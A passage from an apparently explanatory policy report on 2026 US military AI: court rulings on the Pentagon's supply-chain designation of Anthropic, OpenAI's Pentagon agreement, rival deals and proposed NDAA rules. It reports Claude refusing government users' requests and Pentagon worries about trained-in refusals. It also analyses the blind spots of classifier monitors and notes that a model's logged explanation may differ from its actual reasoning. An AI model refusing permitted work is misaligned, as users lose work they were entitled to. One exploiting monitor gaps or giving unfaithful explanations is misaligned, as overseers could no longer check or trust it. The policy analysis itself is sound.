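| What that party might do | sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function to, or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function to, extract data from, or "otherwise manipulate" covered information technology |
| Court | Federal district court, Northern California | D.C. Circuit |
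| Ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by 2-1 |

Neither designation is as broad as Hegseth's post. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a note from the law firm Wiley, the Justice Department told the California court that under section 3252, defence contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. They could also use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to.

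### The California ruling

Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March with a preliminary injunction and ruled against most of them on 27 August. Her ruling covered the president's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation.

She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. Hegseth had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "arrogance". Michael provided more direct evidence in his memo, where he wrote that Anthropic's risk level had risen during the negotiations, partly because the company was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

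The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in silence. Lin rejected this, in part because the government had said in its own filings that the Pentagon feared Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract allowed. By that logic, signing would not have removed the risk. She also pointed out that the Pentagon had accepted the restrictions for two years. This point is weaker, because a buyer may decide that a term it once accepted no longer suits it.

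Lin also found a breach of the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process, because Anthropic had no chance to answer the accusations before the government acted on them. A hearing might have mattered, because Anthropic had evidence against the warning in Michael's memo that it could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. The evidence, which the government did not rebut, was that the company can't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. A deployed model does not change by itself, and a new version replaces it only after the Pentagon and its cloud providers have tested it. Michael repeated the shut-off warning in a declaration on 17 March, but a week later he discussed only the risk from updates.

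She held that section 3252 is about covert acts such as hidden malicious code, and that a company which openly insists on a contract term is not an "adversary". The Pentagon had also skipped steps required by law and its own regulations. It had to tell Congress which less drastic measures it had considered, but Hegseth's six identical letters to committees did not discuss any. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

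The government did not defend Hegseth's ban on all commerce with Anthropic, and conceded that no statute authorised it. Lin also gave weight to officials' later dealings with Anthropic. In April the White House discussed working with the company on its new Mythos model, and according to press reports the National Security Agency began using the model.

Anthropic won only part of its case. Lin rejected its claim that the president's order violated the separation of powers, and she dismissed claims against agencies that had taken no final action. She also left the Pentagon free to drop Claude and buy from someone else.

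### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The appeals court had been less sympathetic to Anthropic from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial management of military technology during a war.

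Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation on 25 September in the D.C. Circuit case *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). They held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into the model, and these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The argument over the overseas operation then left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude "would perform as needed and intended".

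Lin had focused on what Anthropic could do to a model after handing it over, while the majority stressed what the company builds into it beforehand. Anthropic trains Claude on a written "constitution" of values, such as respect for privacy and political freedom. The majority identified a real source of uncertainty, because this training may make a model tend to refuse certain orders even if nobody can switch it off remotely.

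The evidence that this would affect a military mission is weaker. The one set of refusals that Lin's order describes happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The armed forces used a separate version, Claude Gov, and the ban on autonomous warfare was a contract term that no technical block enforced.

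The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It found that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and then given it a fair chance to contest the decision. Section 4713 normally requires notice first, but lets an agency delay it when national security is urgently at stake.

Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's key passage on free speech. The majority accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but it saw "no causal connection between the two". Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI throughout 2024 and 2025, and the Pentagon had responded with a contract. Negotiations continued after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons, and the Pentagon acted only when he refused the term.

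These dates are good evidence that the refusal triggered the designation. They do not show whether speech played a part, because the refusal was a public statement and Michael's memo lists the company's conduct in the press among its reasons. Lin asked whether speech was a "substantial motivating factor" and then required the government to prove that it would have acted anyway, while the majority in the other court asked whether the speech had caused the exclusion. On the most likely reading of the record, Anthropic would have lost its Pentagon business in any case, and officials' anger at its public stance made the response harsher.

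Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded that the statute did not authorise the action, so she did not need to reach the First Amendment question. At the hearing on 19 May, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of "maliciousness", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rao, by contrast, called the model "a fundamental black box".

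The disagreement over the statute is about how broadly to read a phrase such as "otherwise manipulate" when it follows "sabotage" in a list. If the list covers only hostile acts, it does not cover a supplier that openly trains its product to decline some tasks. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

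### Where the cases stand

The two rulings conflict in their reasoning, but the government can obey both. Under section 4713, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work its contractors do for it. It cannot enforce the section 3252 designation or the ban on all commerce with Anthropic, and the agencies covered by Lin's ruling cannot carry out the president's order.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same panel or all its active judges. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the petition's main complaint, that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. In the petition, Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required.

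The request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Clearinghouse. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast. The government had also appealed against Lin's March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

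In the meantime, contractors have to plan around the appeals court's decision. Blank Rome lawyers, in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, suggest that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Stopping would go further than either designation requires and would achieve some of what Hegseth's unlawful ban was meant to. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors unsure what might count.

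### Should a supplier be able to refuse?

Both courts ruled on how the government may treat a company that tries to set limits on military AI, without having to decide who should set those limits.

Hegseth answered that Anthropic wanted to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". After Lin's ruling, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, made a more careful version of the argument. Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor that takes the business, becomes critical to the mission and still reserves control over lawful uses. The Pentagon's reliance on Claude gives Thayer's objection some force, because a limit that looked harmless at signing may later constrain a commander who can't quickly switch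 models.

The government also argues that a supplier's ability to alter its model is a risk in itself. Nobody can fully inspect a language model, and tests might miss a tendency its maker had trained into it. But this is true of every supplier, and the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model. OpenAI, which announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the president's order, said that it too kept full discretion over its safeguards. Anthropic differed in that the Pentagon no longer trusted it, and the Pentagon had little evidence for that distrust beyond the company's terms, questions and public statements.

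Anthropic argues from the ordinary commercial principle that a seller may choose its terms and a buyer that dislikes them may go elsewhere. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon could choose its contractors and offered to help it move to another one. On this view, Anthropic never had a veto, because the government could still do whatever the law allowed with a different model. The Pentagon's agreements with other suppliers in May support this. They also show that a single refusal achieves little, since Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons do not apply to anyone using a rival's model.

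Anthropic's argument is strongest where it distinguishes ending a contract from punishing a company. Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, observed that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels, but invoked a rarely used security law instead. The government replies that it also received Claude through other firms, such as Palantir, so cancelling Anthropic's own contract would not have removed the model. That is a reasonable ground for excluding Claude from Pentagon systems, although Lin noted that Michael never mentioned it in his memo and that ordinary subcontracting rules might have been enough. It can't justify forbidding a firm that sells boots to the army from using Claude in its accounts department. Anthropic estimated that the measures together could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A threat on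 that scale would also make other suppliers hesitate to ask for their own limits.

Retired senior officers and former service secretaries filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did employees of OpenAI and Google in their personal capacities. Only one of the outside briefs listed in the D.C. Circuit's opinion, Thayer's, supported the government. The number of briefs on each side is not evidence of who is right in law, but the briefs do show that the dispute was not simply between soldiers and technologists.

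Some members of Congress argue against leaving the decision to either the company or the Pentagon, and propose to put limits into statute. A company can drop its terms when its managers change or a competitor undercuts it, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive. A statute would bind every supplier and every administration until Congress changed it. Amodei's argument that the law on surveillance has not caught up also supports a statute, because if he is right, a clause in one company's contract can only be a stopgap.

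Congress may not act for years, and until it does, the limits will depend on what the Pentagon and its suppliers agree to. Congress would also have to enforce any law it passed, as its existing role in supply-chain designations shows. In his letters to the congressional committees, Hegseth left out the explanation that section 3252 requires, and the committees did not ask for it.

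## OpenAI's agreement and its technical safeguards

OpenAI took a position between the Pentagon's and Anthropic's. On 27 February 2026, the day Anthropic's deadline expired, it agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for all lawful purposes. OpenAI said it had kept much the same limits as Anthropic wanted, and that they would hold better because OpenAI itself would run the model.

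OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which the company published the next day, lists three red lines:

- no use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance
- no use "to direct autonomous weapons systems"
- no use for high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system that scores citizens.

OpenAI argued that a usage policy, a list of uses the customer agrees to avoid, is weak protection by itself. Anthropic's experience supports this, since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its own terms. OpenAI promised three layers of protection besides the contract. Its models would run only in the cloud, meaning in data centres, and never on "edge" devices such as drones. OpenAI would operate a safety stack, a combination of filters, classifiers and model training that blocks forbidden uses. OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances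 would also work alongside the Pentagon's users.

A filter has the advantage of working at the moment of use, while a claim for breach of contract comes afterwards. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, criticizes the deal in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) but considers the safety stack perhaps its most meaningful protection. In the abstract of a longer 2026 paper, she suggests that OpenAI's control of the infrastructure could constrain the Pentagon more in practice than the terms Anthropic had asked for.

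If so, it is odd that the Pentagon agreed. In *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, Laperruque (2026) asked how restrictions that the government had just denounced could become acceptable within hours. The contract's wording largely explains why.

### The weapons clause

The published text allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, "operational requirements" and established safety protocols. It bars using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons", but only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", a condition that is absent from the corresponding red line in OpenAI's list.

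The condition matters because neither Directive 3000.09 nor any US statute requires a person to approve each engagement. If "human control" in the contract means that a person selects or approves the target, OpenAI's model could direct an autonomous weapon that has passed the senior reviews, because no policy requires that kind of control for such a weapon. If it means the directive's looser standard, appropriate levels of human judgment, the clause applies to every weapon but prohibits only what the directive already prohibits, and Pentagon officials decide what is appropriate. Under either reading, if the Pentagon had approved a weapon that could strike without a person's approval, the clause would not require anyone to approve the strike on the missile launcher.

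The word "independently" may narrow the clause further. If a model chose targets while an officer watched and could stop it, the Pentagon might argue that the model was not acting independently. Like the limit on weapons, the limit on other high-stakes decisions is conditional. It applies only where the "same authorities" require a human decision-maker's approval.

The clause still benefits OpenAI. In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), Tillipman explains that repeating a legal duty in a contract can change the remedies. If the Pentagon broke its own directive, OpenAI could treat that as a breach of the agreement. The clause would also become stricter if Congress passed a law requiring human control.

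OpenAI's later statements suggest that it reads the red line less strictly than the wording implies. In July OpenAI published principles for national security work, under which appropriate human judgment "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action". People must instead make informed decisions about the type of target, the area, the duration and other constraints on the system's use. A commander who released a drone to hunt mobile launchers in a marked area for two hours might meet this standard. Targeting is "not categorically disallowed", though OpenAI promises to examine such uses more closely.

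Yet OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), the post that introduced the principles, repeats the ban on directing autonomous weapons as a contractual restriction and describes it as consistent with them. The ban and the principles are consistent only if the ban is limited to weapons that lack appropriate human judgment, which is close to the Pentagon's own standard. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* had pointed out the similarity in February, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "human responsibility for the use of force".

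### Does the contract fix today's rules?

A limit that depends on Pentagon policy can weaken when the policy changes, and the president has since ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09. OpenAI had already said that the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so the Pentagon must keep to the current standards even if they are later relaxed. Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, added on X that the company intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing.

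The published wording gives little support to the claim that the contract freezes existing law and policy. Only the sentence on testing cites a dated version of the directive, that of 25 January 2023. It requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems to undergo "rigorous verification, validation, and testing". The sentence on human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date. The surveillance paragraph includes years only in the names of statutes, such as the National Security Act of 1947. Congress has amended that act many times, so the parties are very unlikely to have meant the original text. If the contract freezes any requirement about weapons, it is the one for testing rather than the one for human control.

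Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, doubt that the agreement freezes even that much, because the testing sentence describes the directive without making it a term of the contract. Tillipman, more cautiously, thinks the date suggests that the parties had one version in mind, but that whether the agreement fixes that version depends on language OpenAI hasn't published, such as a phrase adopting the rules "as in effect on" a certain day.

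Howard and Versweyveld also rely on a line of Supreme Court cases, some more helpful than others. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), savings banks had contracts that required them to comply with all applicable statutes. The Court took this to include later statutes, which supports the view that an undated reference to the law covers later changes to it. In an older case, a railway had promised a couple free travel for life, and the Court would not enforce the promise after Congress banned free passes. That case shows that a contract can't permit what a later law forbids, whereas OpenAI needs the Pentagon to honour a strict rule after the law has become looser. A customer can promise to do less than the law allows, and Anthropic's original terms contained such promises. OpenAI and the Pentagon could have agreed to one, but it doesn't appear in the published sentences.

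Several outside lawyers reached similar conclusions. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI pointed out that the Pentagon has to follow the law and its own policy but can change that policy whenever it wants. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, called the text after "all lawful use" mostly "window dressing", and Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, agreed. They were all judging excerpts, and the full agreement might contain a clause that proves them wrong. But OpenAI had a strong reason to publish such a clause once the criticism began. When The Intercept (2026) asked for specific contract language in March, a spokesperson sent links to Altman's earlier public statements.

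### What cloud-only deployment prevents

OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon needs its model on board, because an enemy can cut the link to a data centre. This holds for weapons like the Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia, which had no antennas to contact an operator. OpenAI's models could not have steered them under a cloud-only agreement. However, the largest language models also need far more computing power than the minicomputer in those drones could supply, so few engineers would have tried to run one on board even without the cloud-only rule.

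Keeping a model in a data centre does not stop it from choosing targets for weapons that are still connected. In the launcher hunt, an agent could find the vehicle in satellite images, select it, pick a missile and send the coordinates through the same software that an officer would use. The missile can fly to those coordinates without a language model. Whether a person must click "approve" before launch depends on a setting in the targeting software or a commander's order, not on where the model runs.

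Anthropic considered and rejected a similar arrangement during its own negotiations, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site that summarised reporting by The Atlantic. Under that proposal, Claude would have analysed intelligence before operations without making decisions to kill. Anthropic reasoned that the boundary between cloud and edge is "less a wall and more of a gradient". Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* explains that the boundary is blurred because drones can fly in mesh networks, which pass data between drones and can include data centres. Some drones in Ukraine already use a small onboard model for split-second recognition and leave the rest to the cloud. Armed forces will want to keep that connection for as long as they can because the better models run in the cloud.

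Cloud-only deployment therefore protects against weapons that keep operating on their own after losing their connection, but it provides very little protection against connected systems in which software selects the targets.

It also does not affect decision support. Genetic Literacy Project's *Pentagon nears use of untested AI in life-and-death war targeting decisions* (2026), an extract from another outlet's report, describes an example given by a defence official. Staff might enter a list of possible targets into a generative model on a classified system and ask it to rank them, taking account of where aircraft are. The model could in theory be ChatGPT or Grok. The official would not confirm that anyone was doing this. OpenAI's published terms would not prohibit it, provided that a person made whatever decisions the rules reserve for people.

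### What the safety stack can see

The safety stack uses classifiers to monitor how the main model is used. A classifier is a model that reads the requests going into the main model, or the answers coming out, and estimates whether they belong to a forbidden category. OpenAI can then block the exchange or flag it for review. OpenAI says running and updating classifiers will let it "independently verify" that nobody has crossed its red lines.

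Classifiers could detect violations of some red lines because the evidence would have to pass through OpenAI's servers. If a user asked the model to score every resident of a city for political loyalty, the request itself would reveal the purpose. A classifier could also detect an agent trying to send an order directly to a weapon. But it can analyze only the traffic to and from the model. In the launcher case, it could process the ranked list of targets but couldn't determine whether an officer studied the list for ten minutes or approved it without looking. Transformer reports that a source familiar with the negotiations told The Verge that classifiers couldn't confirm whether a person had reviewed a decision to attack before the strike.

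Surveillance poses a different difficulty because one query about one phone's movements looks like routine analysis, and a forbidden programme may become visible only when someone compares thousands of queries. A programme aimed at a whole population has to use the model constantly, so a filter that caught a small share of the queries might expose it, but only if OpenAI could keep records and find out where the data came from. In its July principles, OpenAI mentions audit logs for high-risk uses but accepts that its visibility "may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive settings. It has not published what its staff can see on the Pentagon's classified networks.

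A larger uncertainty is whether OpenAI may block something the Pentagon considers lawful. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over the safety stack, but The Verge's source said the classifiers could not stop an action the government had determined to be legal. Tillipman notes that the published text doesn't settle whether the permission for all lawful purposes or OpenAI's discretion prevails. The Pentagon's preference for fewer restrictions is clearer. In his January strategy, Hegseth told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), the department also proposed a term requiring "minimal refusal rates", although both sides deny that the final contract contains it.

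The president's June memorandum, NSPM-11, made OpenAI's position harder to sustain because it directs agencies to ensure that no supplier can block an AI system they depend on. OpenAI appears to have that ability if it can update its classifiers whenever it likes. Either the Pentagon has made an exception, or it doesn't regard the classifiers as interference, or OpenAI has less discretion than it claimed in February. No public evidence shows which explanation is correct.

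### What OpenAI could do about a breach

OpenAI describes its cleared staff as "in the loop", but not in the sense used in weapons policy. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), the February agreement lets OpenAI place engineers in combatant commands and other "warfighting support settings" to help government personnel use the system. These engineers may notice misuse that no classifier would catch, but nothing published gives them the power to stop it, and secrecy rules limit whom they could tell. Tillipman quotes Altman telling employees in March, "You do not get to make operational decisions."

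If OpenAI finds a breach, its stated remedy is to terminate the contract. Termination withdraws the whole service, which is too drastic for a minor violation, and it comes after the forbidden use has already happened. OpenAI's right to terminate is also unclear. In an ordinary federal contract, a supplier in a dispute must usually keep working and claim money later. The Pentagon awarded the July 2025 AI contracts as "other transactions", a flexible type of agreement outside those rules, and the February document amends OpenAI's July contract. OpenAI's right to terminate therefore depends on the terms the two sides negotiated, which they haven't disclosed.

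The government might not let a supplier leave in wartime. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that, if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used its legal powers to keep the model until it had a replacement. Altman seemed to rely less on legal rights than on bargaining power. He hoped that OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to want them "even if our safety stack annoys them". That may work while OpenAI is ahead of its rivals, but a competitor's next release could end that lead.

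### The surveillance amendment

The February text prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with" existing legal authorities. Critics objected that those authorities had permitted large surveillance programmes. Some users boycotted OpenAI, and hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. Altman conceded that the deal had been "rushed", and OpenAI announced new terms on 2 March.

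Under the amendment, the Pentagon may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon "understands" this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through the purchase or use of "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The wording on purchased data addresses Amodei's complaint. The government regards buying such data as lawful, so a ban on using it to track Americans would restrict the Pentagon more than the law does. The published weapons clause, which the March amendment left unchanged, adds no such restriction beyond the law.

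The word "intentionally" could undo much of the prohibition on domestic surveillance. Laperruque, a specialist in surveillance law, explains that agencies generally describe their collection of Americans' data during foreign intelligence work as incidental. US Special Operations Command once bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1 percent of them were American, the purchase covered nearly a million Americans, and the command could still have said that it was not deliberately tracking any of them. Tillipman warns that the qualifier "may swallow the prohibition" unless the contract defines domestic surveillance to include such foreseeable results.

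The government has also long argued that "surveillance" means collecting data, not searching data it already holds. An analyst who asked the model which people in a purchased database had visited a certain mosque would be acting deliberately, but might not be conducting surveillance under the government's definition. Whether one search amounts to "tracking" or "monitoring" is unclear, and OpenAI has published no definitions. The amendment opens with "consistent with applicable laws", which the Pentagon could read as limiting the ban to what is already illegal.

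OpenAI also announced that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use its services under this agreement. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Altman wrote that they would need "a follow-on modification" to the contract. Laperruque considers the exclusion meaningful because these agencies buy a lot of data and have wide surveillance powers. But he asks whether they could still use the services through a joint task force or by having another part of the Pentagon run their queries. OpenAI described the exclusion but did not publish its wording. A University of Oxford commentary points out that neither OpenAI's agreement nor Anthropic's prohibits mass surveillance of foreigners.

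### What Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. The little that is known suggests that its competitors accepted looser terms.

Google confirmed in April that it had signed a classified deal, according to The Next Web. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* notes that the full details are classified, so public knowledge of the deal comes mostly from a report by The Information, which relied on an anonymous source. eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* and Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) repeat that report's main findings. For xAI, the public knows only that Grok is permitted in classified systems, which a defence official confirmed in Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026).

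| | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | "all lawful purposes" | "any lawful government purpose" | "all lawful use" |
| Autonomous weapons | no independent direction where law or policy requires human control | "should not be used for" them "without appropriate human oversight and control" | unknown |
| Safety filters | OpenAI claims "full discretion" | Google must help adjust them at the government's request | unknown |
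| Evidence | excerpts the company published | press report from an anonymous source | a defence official's confirmation |

Google's reported weapons clause is better than OpenAI's because it expressly covers target selection and applies whether or not any policy requires human control. But its "should not" is weaker than OpenAI's "will not", and Google reportedly gave up any right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called the wording "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". More than 580 Google employees had urged the company the day before to refuse such a deal. If the report is accurate, the most important difference is that Google agreed to loosen its filters on request, whereas OpenAI's case for its agreement depends on its filters.

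Nobody has published xAI's terms, so there is no basis for concluding that it has no limits. Altman predicted to employees that at least one competitor, presumably xAI, would in effect tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want," but a competitor's prediction is not evidence of what the contract says.

OpenAI's filters have the same weakness as Anthropic's refusal, because an officer could give a blocked task to another company's model. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI, which would also bind its competitors. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still listed the uses OpenAI wanted Congress to cover as an open question.

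## Limits proposed in the US Congress

A law would bind the Pentagon and all its suppliers, which neither Anthropic's refusal nor OpenAI's filters could do. In June 2026 the House and Senate armed services committees wrote rules for military AI into their versions of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, the annual bill that sets US defence policy. Negotiators released a combined text on 8 December, but it was not yet law. The Senate committee's version, the more detailed one, would put much of Directive 3000.09 into statute and make it official policy to use AI more widely.

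### The case for a statute

Supporters of a statute point out that the other limits are easier to change. The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive and can renegotiate a classified contract without telling the public, while members of Congress have to vote in public to change a law.

Writing tests and reviews into law would also stop Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board from waiving them, since it can waive only non-statutory requirements. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urges Congress to use the 2027 act to protect safety, ethics and the department's legal obligations.

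One objection is that fixed rules become outdated quickly and may hold back useful systems. *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general and the service's former chief information officer. He favours legislative oversight of AI in targeting, but expects the hard part to be "loosening the restrictions in a timely fashion" as the tools improve. For example, a law requiring an analyst to check every label on a drone video might waste time once the software made fewer mistakes than the analyst.

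Congress passes a defence authorization act every year, so it can partly remedy a bad provision by correcting it in the next act. The Pentagon has not been especially quick to update its own rules. It has substantially revised its directive on autonomous weapons only once since 2012, and the current version still leaves out most of the agents that help to choose targets.

### Judgment and responsibility in the Senate text

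*Senate Bill 4784* (2026) would add a section on autonomous weapons and AI to title 10 of the US Code. The defense secretary would have to ensure that personnel "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", consistently monitor deployed autonomous weapons that use AI, and remain responsible for them. The design and use of each system would also have to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

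Neither phrase requires a person to approve each attack. A commander can be responsible for a strike even when a machine chose the target. In the hunt for the missile launcher, a commander who released an autonomous weapon into a marked area might satisfy both standards. The bill would therefore do little to strengthen OpenAI's weapons clause, which applies where law or policy "requires human control".

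The bill tries to define appropriate levels of judgment, and sets two. Level 1 covers weapons whose failure would pose little or no risk to human life or safety, and Level 2 covers those whose failure would pose moderate or high risk. These are levels of risk, since the definitions don't describe what a person has to do at either one.

For AI that is not a weapon, Level 2 covers systems that use legally protected personal or health data and systems whose failure would severely affect their mission. This definition doesn't mention civilians, although an agent that put a school on a target list could endanger many of them. But the bill lists preventing harm to civilians among the purposes of the classification, so officials could still consider that harm.

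### Stopping a weapon and recording its decisions

The more practical requirements apply "to the maximum extent practicable":

- Operators can supervise the weapon during its mission.
- Commanders or operators can intervene, or end the use of force, at every stage.
- A fail-safe allows manual control if an enemy jams, deceives or attacks the system.
- Operators receive enough information about the weapon's status and "decision logic" to understand and control it.
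- The system keeps records of target-selection data, decision logic and what its operators did.

The first three also apply only "when appropriate given system design". This qualification could remove much of the protection, because a manufacturer could build a drone without an antenna and then argue that remote intervention was not appropriate for that design.

A stricter clause in the same section requires the secretary to design and deploy AI so that operators can "disengage or deactivate" systems that behave in unintended or illegal ways, with no exception for cases where this is impracticable. On its own, this clause would seem to rule out weapons like the Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia, which nobody could call back. Pentagon lawyers would probably read the clauses together and favour the looser one, so Congress would need to settle the conflict if it wanted a firm rule.

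The records would be most useful after something went wrong. If a missile hit a bus instead of the launcher, investigators could see which vehicle the agent proposed, what data it used and what the officer did before approving the strike. A language model's decision logic is harder to record because nobody can fully inspect the model. The log might contain the model's written explanation, which could differ from the process that produced its answer. The clause also does not require the Pentagon to send the records to Congress.

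The Pentagon would have to train operators and regularly assess whether they could still identify targets manually. Operators would also need a way to report doubts about a weapon without fear of reprisal.

### Reviews, incidents and waivers

The bill keeps the directive's two senior reviews but changes who conducts them. The directive requires three officials to approve a weapon. Under the bill, one official would verify it in consultation with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. That official would be the under secretary for research and engineering, the post Emil Michael held during the dispute with Anthropic, or anyone else the secretary designated. The under secretary for policy would lose a guaranteed role, so on this point the bill would be weaker than the directive it is based on.

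The reviews would be stricter in other ways. Each verification would expire after three years, and some weapons that the directive had exempted would also need one. Reviewers would have to confirm that a design could "accommodate varying levels of human oversight without requiring redesign", which would make it easier to restore or remove human oversight.

Three years is a long time for software that suppliers may replace within months. The bill would treat a "substantially similar variant" of a verified system as verified, but it leaves open whether a new version of a language model qualifies. The bill also requires routine testing throughout a system's life. Arms Control Today reports that the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration wants to cut, would have to ensure that systems worked against adversaries who adapt.

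The Senate text would also set up a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses can reveal a fault before it kills anyone. The House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee draft with a summary, proposes a similar programme to track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities from development through to operation.

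The U.S. Senate bill would also require large suppliers to tell the Pentagon about "materially concerning model behavior", such as deception, evasion of safeguards or unauthorised autonomous action. A supplier would have 72 hours to report an acute risk to national security, and the defense secretary would then have seven days to notify the armed services committees. Congress could therefore learn of a problem even if the Pentagon had not noticed it first. But suppliers can report only what they know, and Anthropic, for example, could not see how the Pentagon was using Claude.

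The Senate text allows exemptions from its requirements, and these need oversight as well. The defence act for fiscal 2026 already requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees of waivers of the directive's senior reviews. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, the notice includes a description of the weapon systems, the rationale and the expected duration. Lawfare, a national security law publication, says that section 1061 of the act also lets Congress see the department's legal analysis.

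The duty to report makes it harder to waive the reviews unnoticed, but it does not let the committees block a waiver. The committees also learn nothing from a waiver notice about weapons that pass their reviews or software that never needed a review.

### Congress also wants more agents

The same section of the Senate bill would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities to the extent practicable", with appropriate human oversight. Other sections would help carry out that policy. One would order an "ecosystem" for using AI agents "at scale and speed", with rules on who may build or modify agents and a searchable register of approved ones, covering networks at several security levels. Another would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems, an idea the committee approved more than three months before Hegseth announced his own version.

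Some of these measures would improve control. The Pentagon would have to issue binding security standards for agents by 15 December 2027. The standards would cover what each agent may do, which data it may read and how staff should respond if it acts without authority. Even a complete register of agents would be progress, because the Pentagon already struggles to keep track of them.

The bill does less to address whether the agents are right. It requires yearly briefings on GenAI.mil that must cover a dozen matters, including the number of daily users, the length of prompts and how often people return, but not how often the models gave wrong answers. The briefings would mostly produce better versions of the usage figures that Senator Warren had already criticised.

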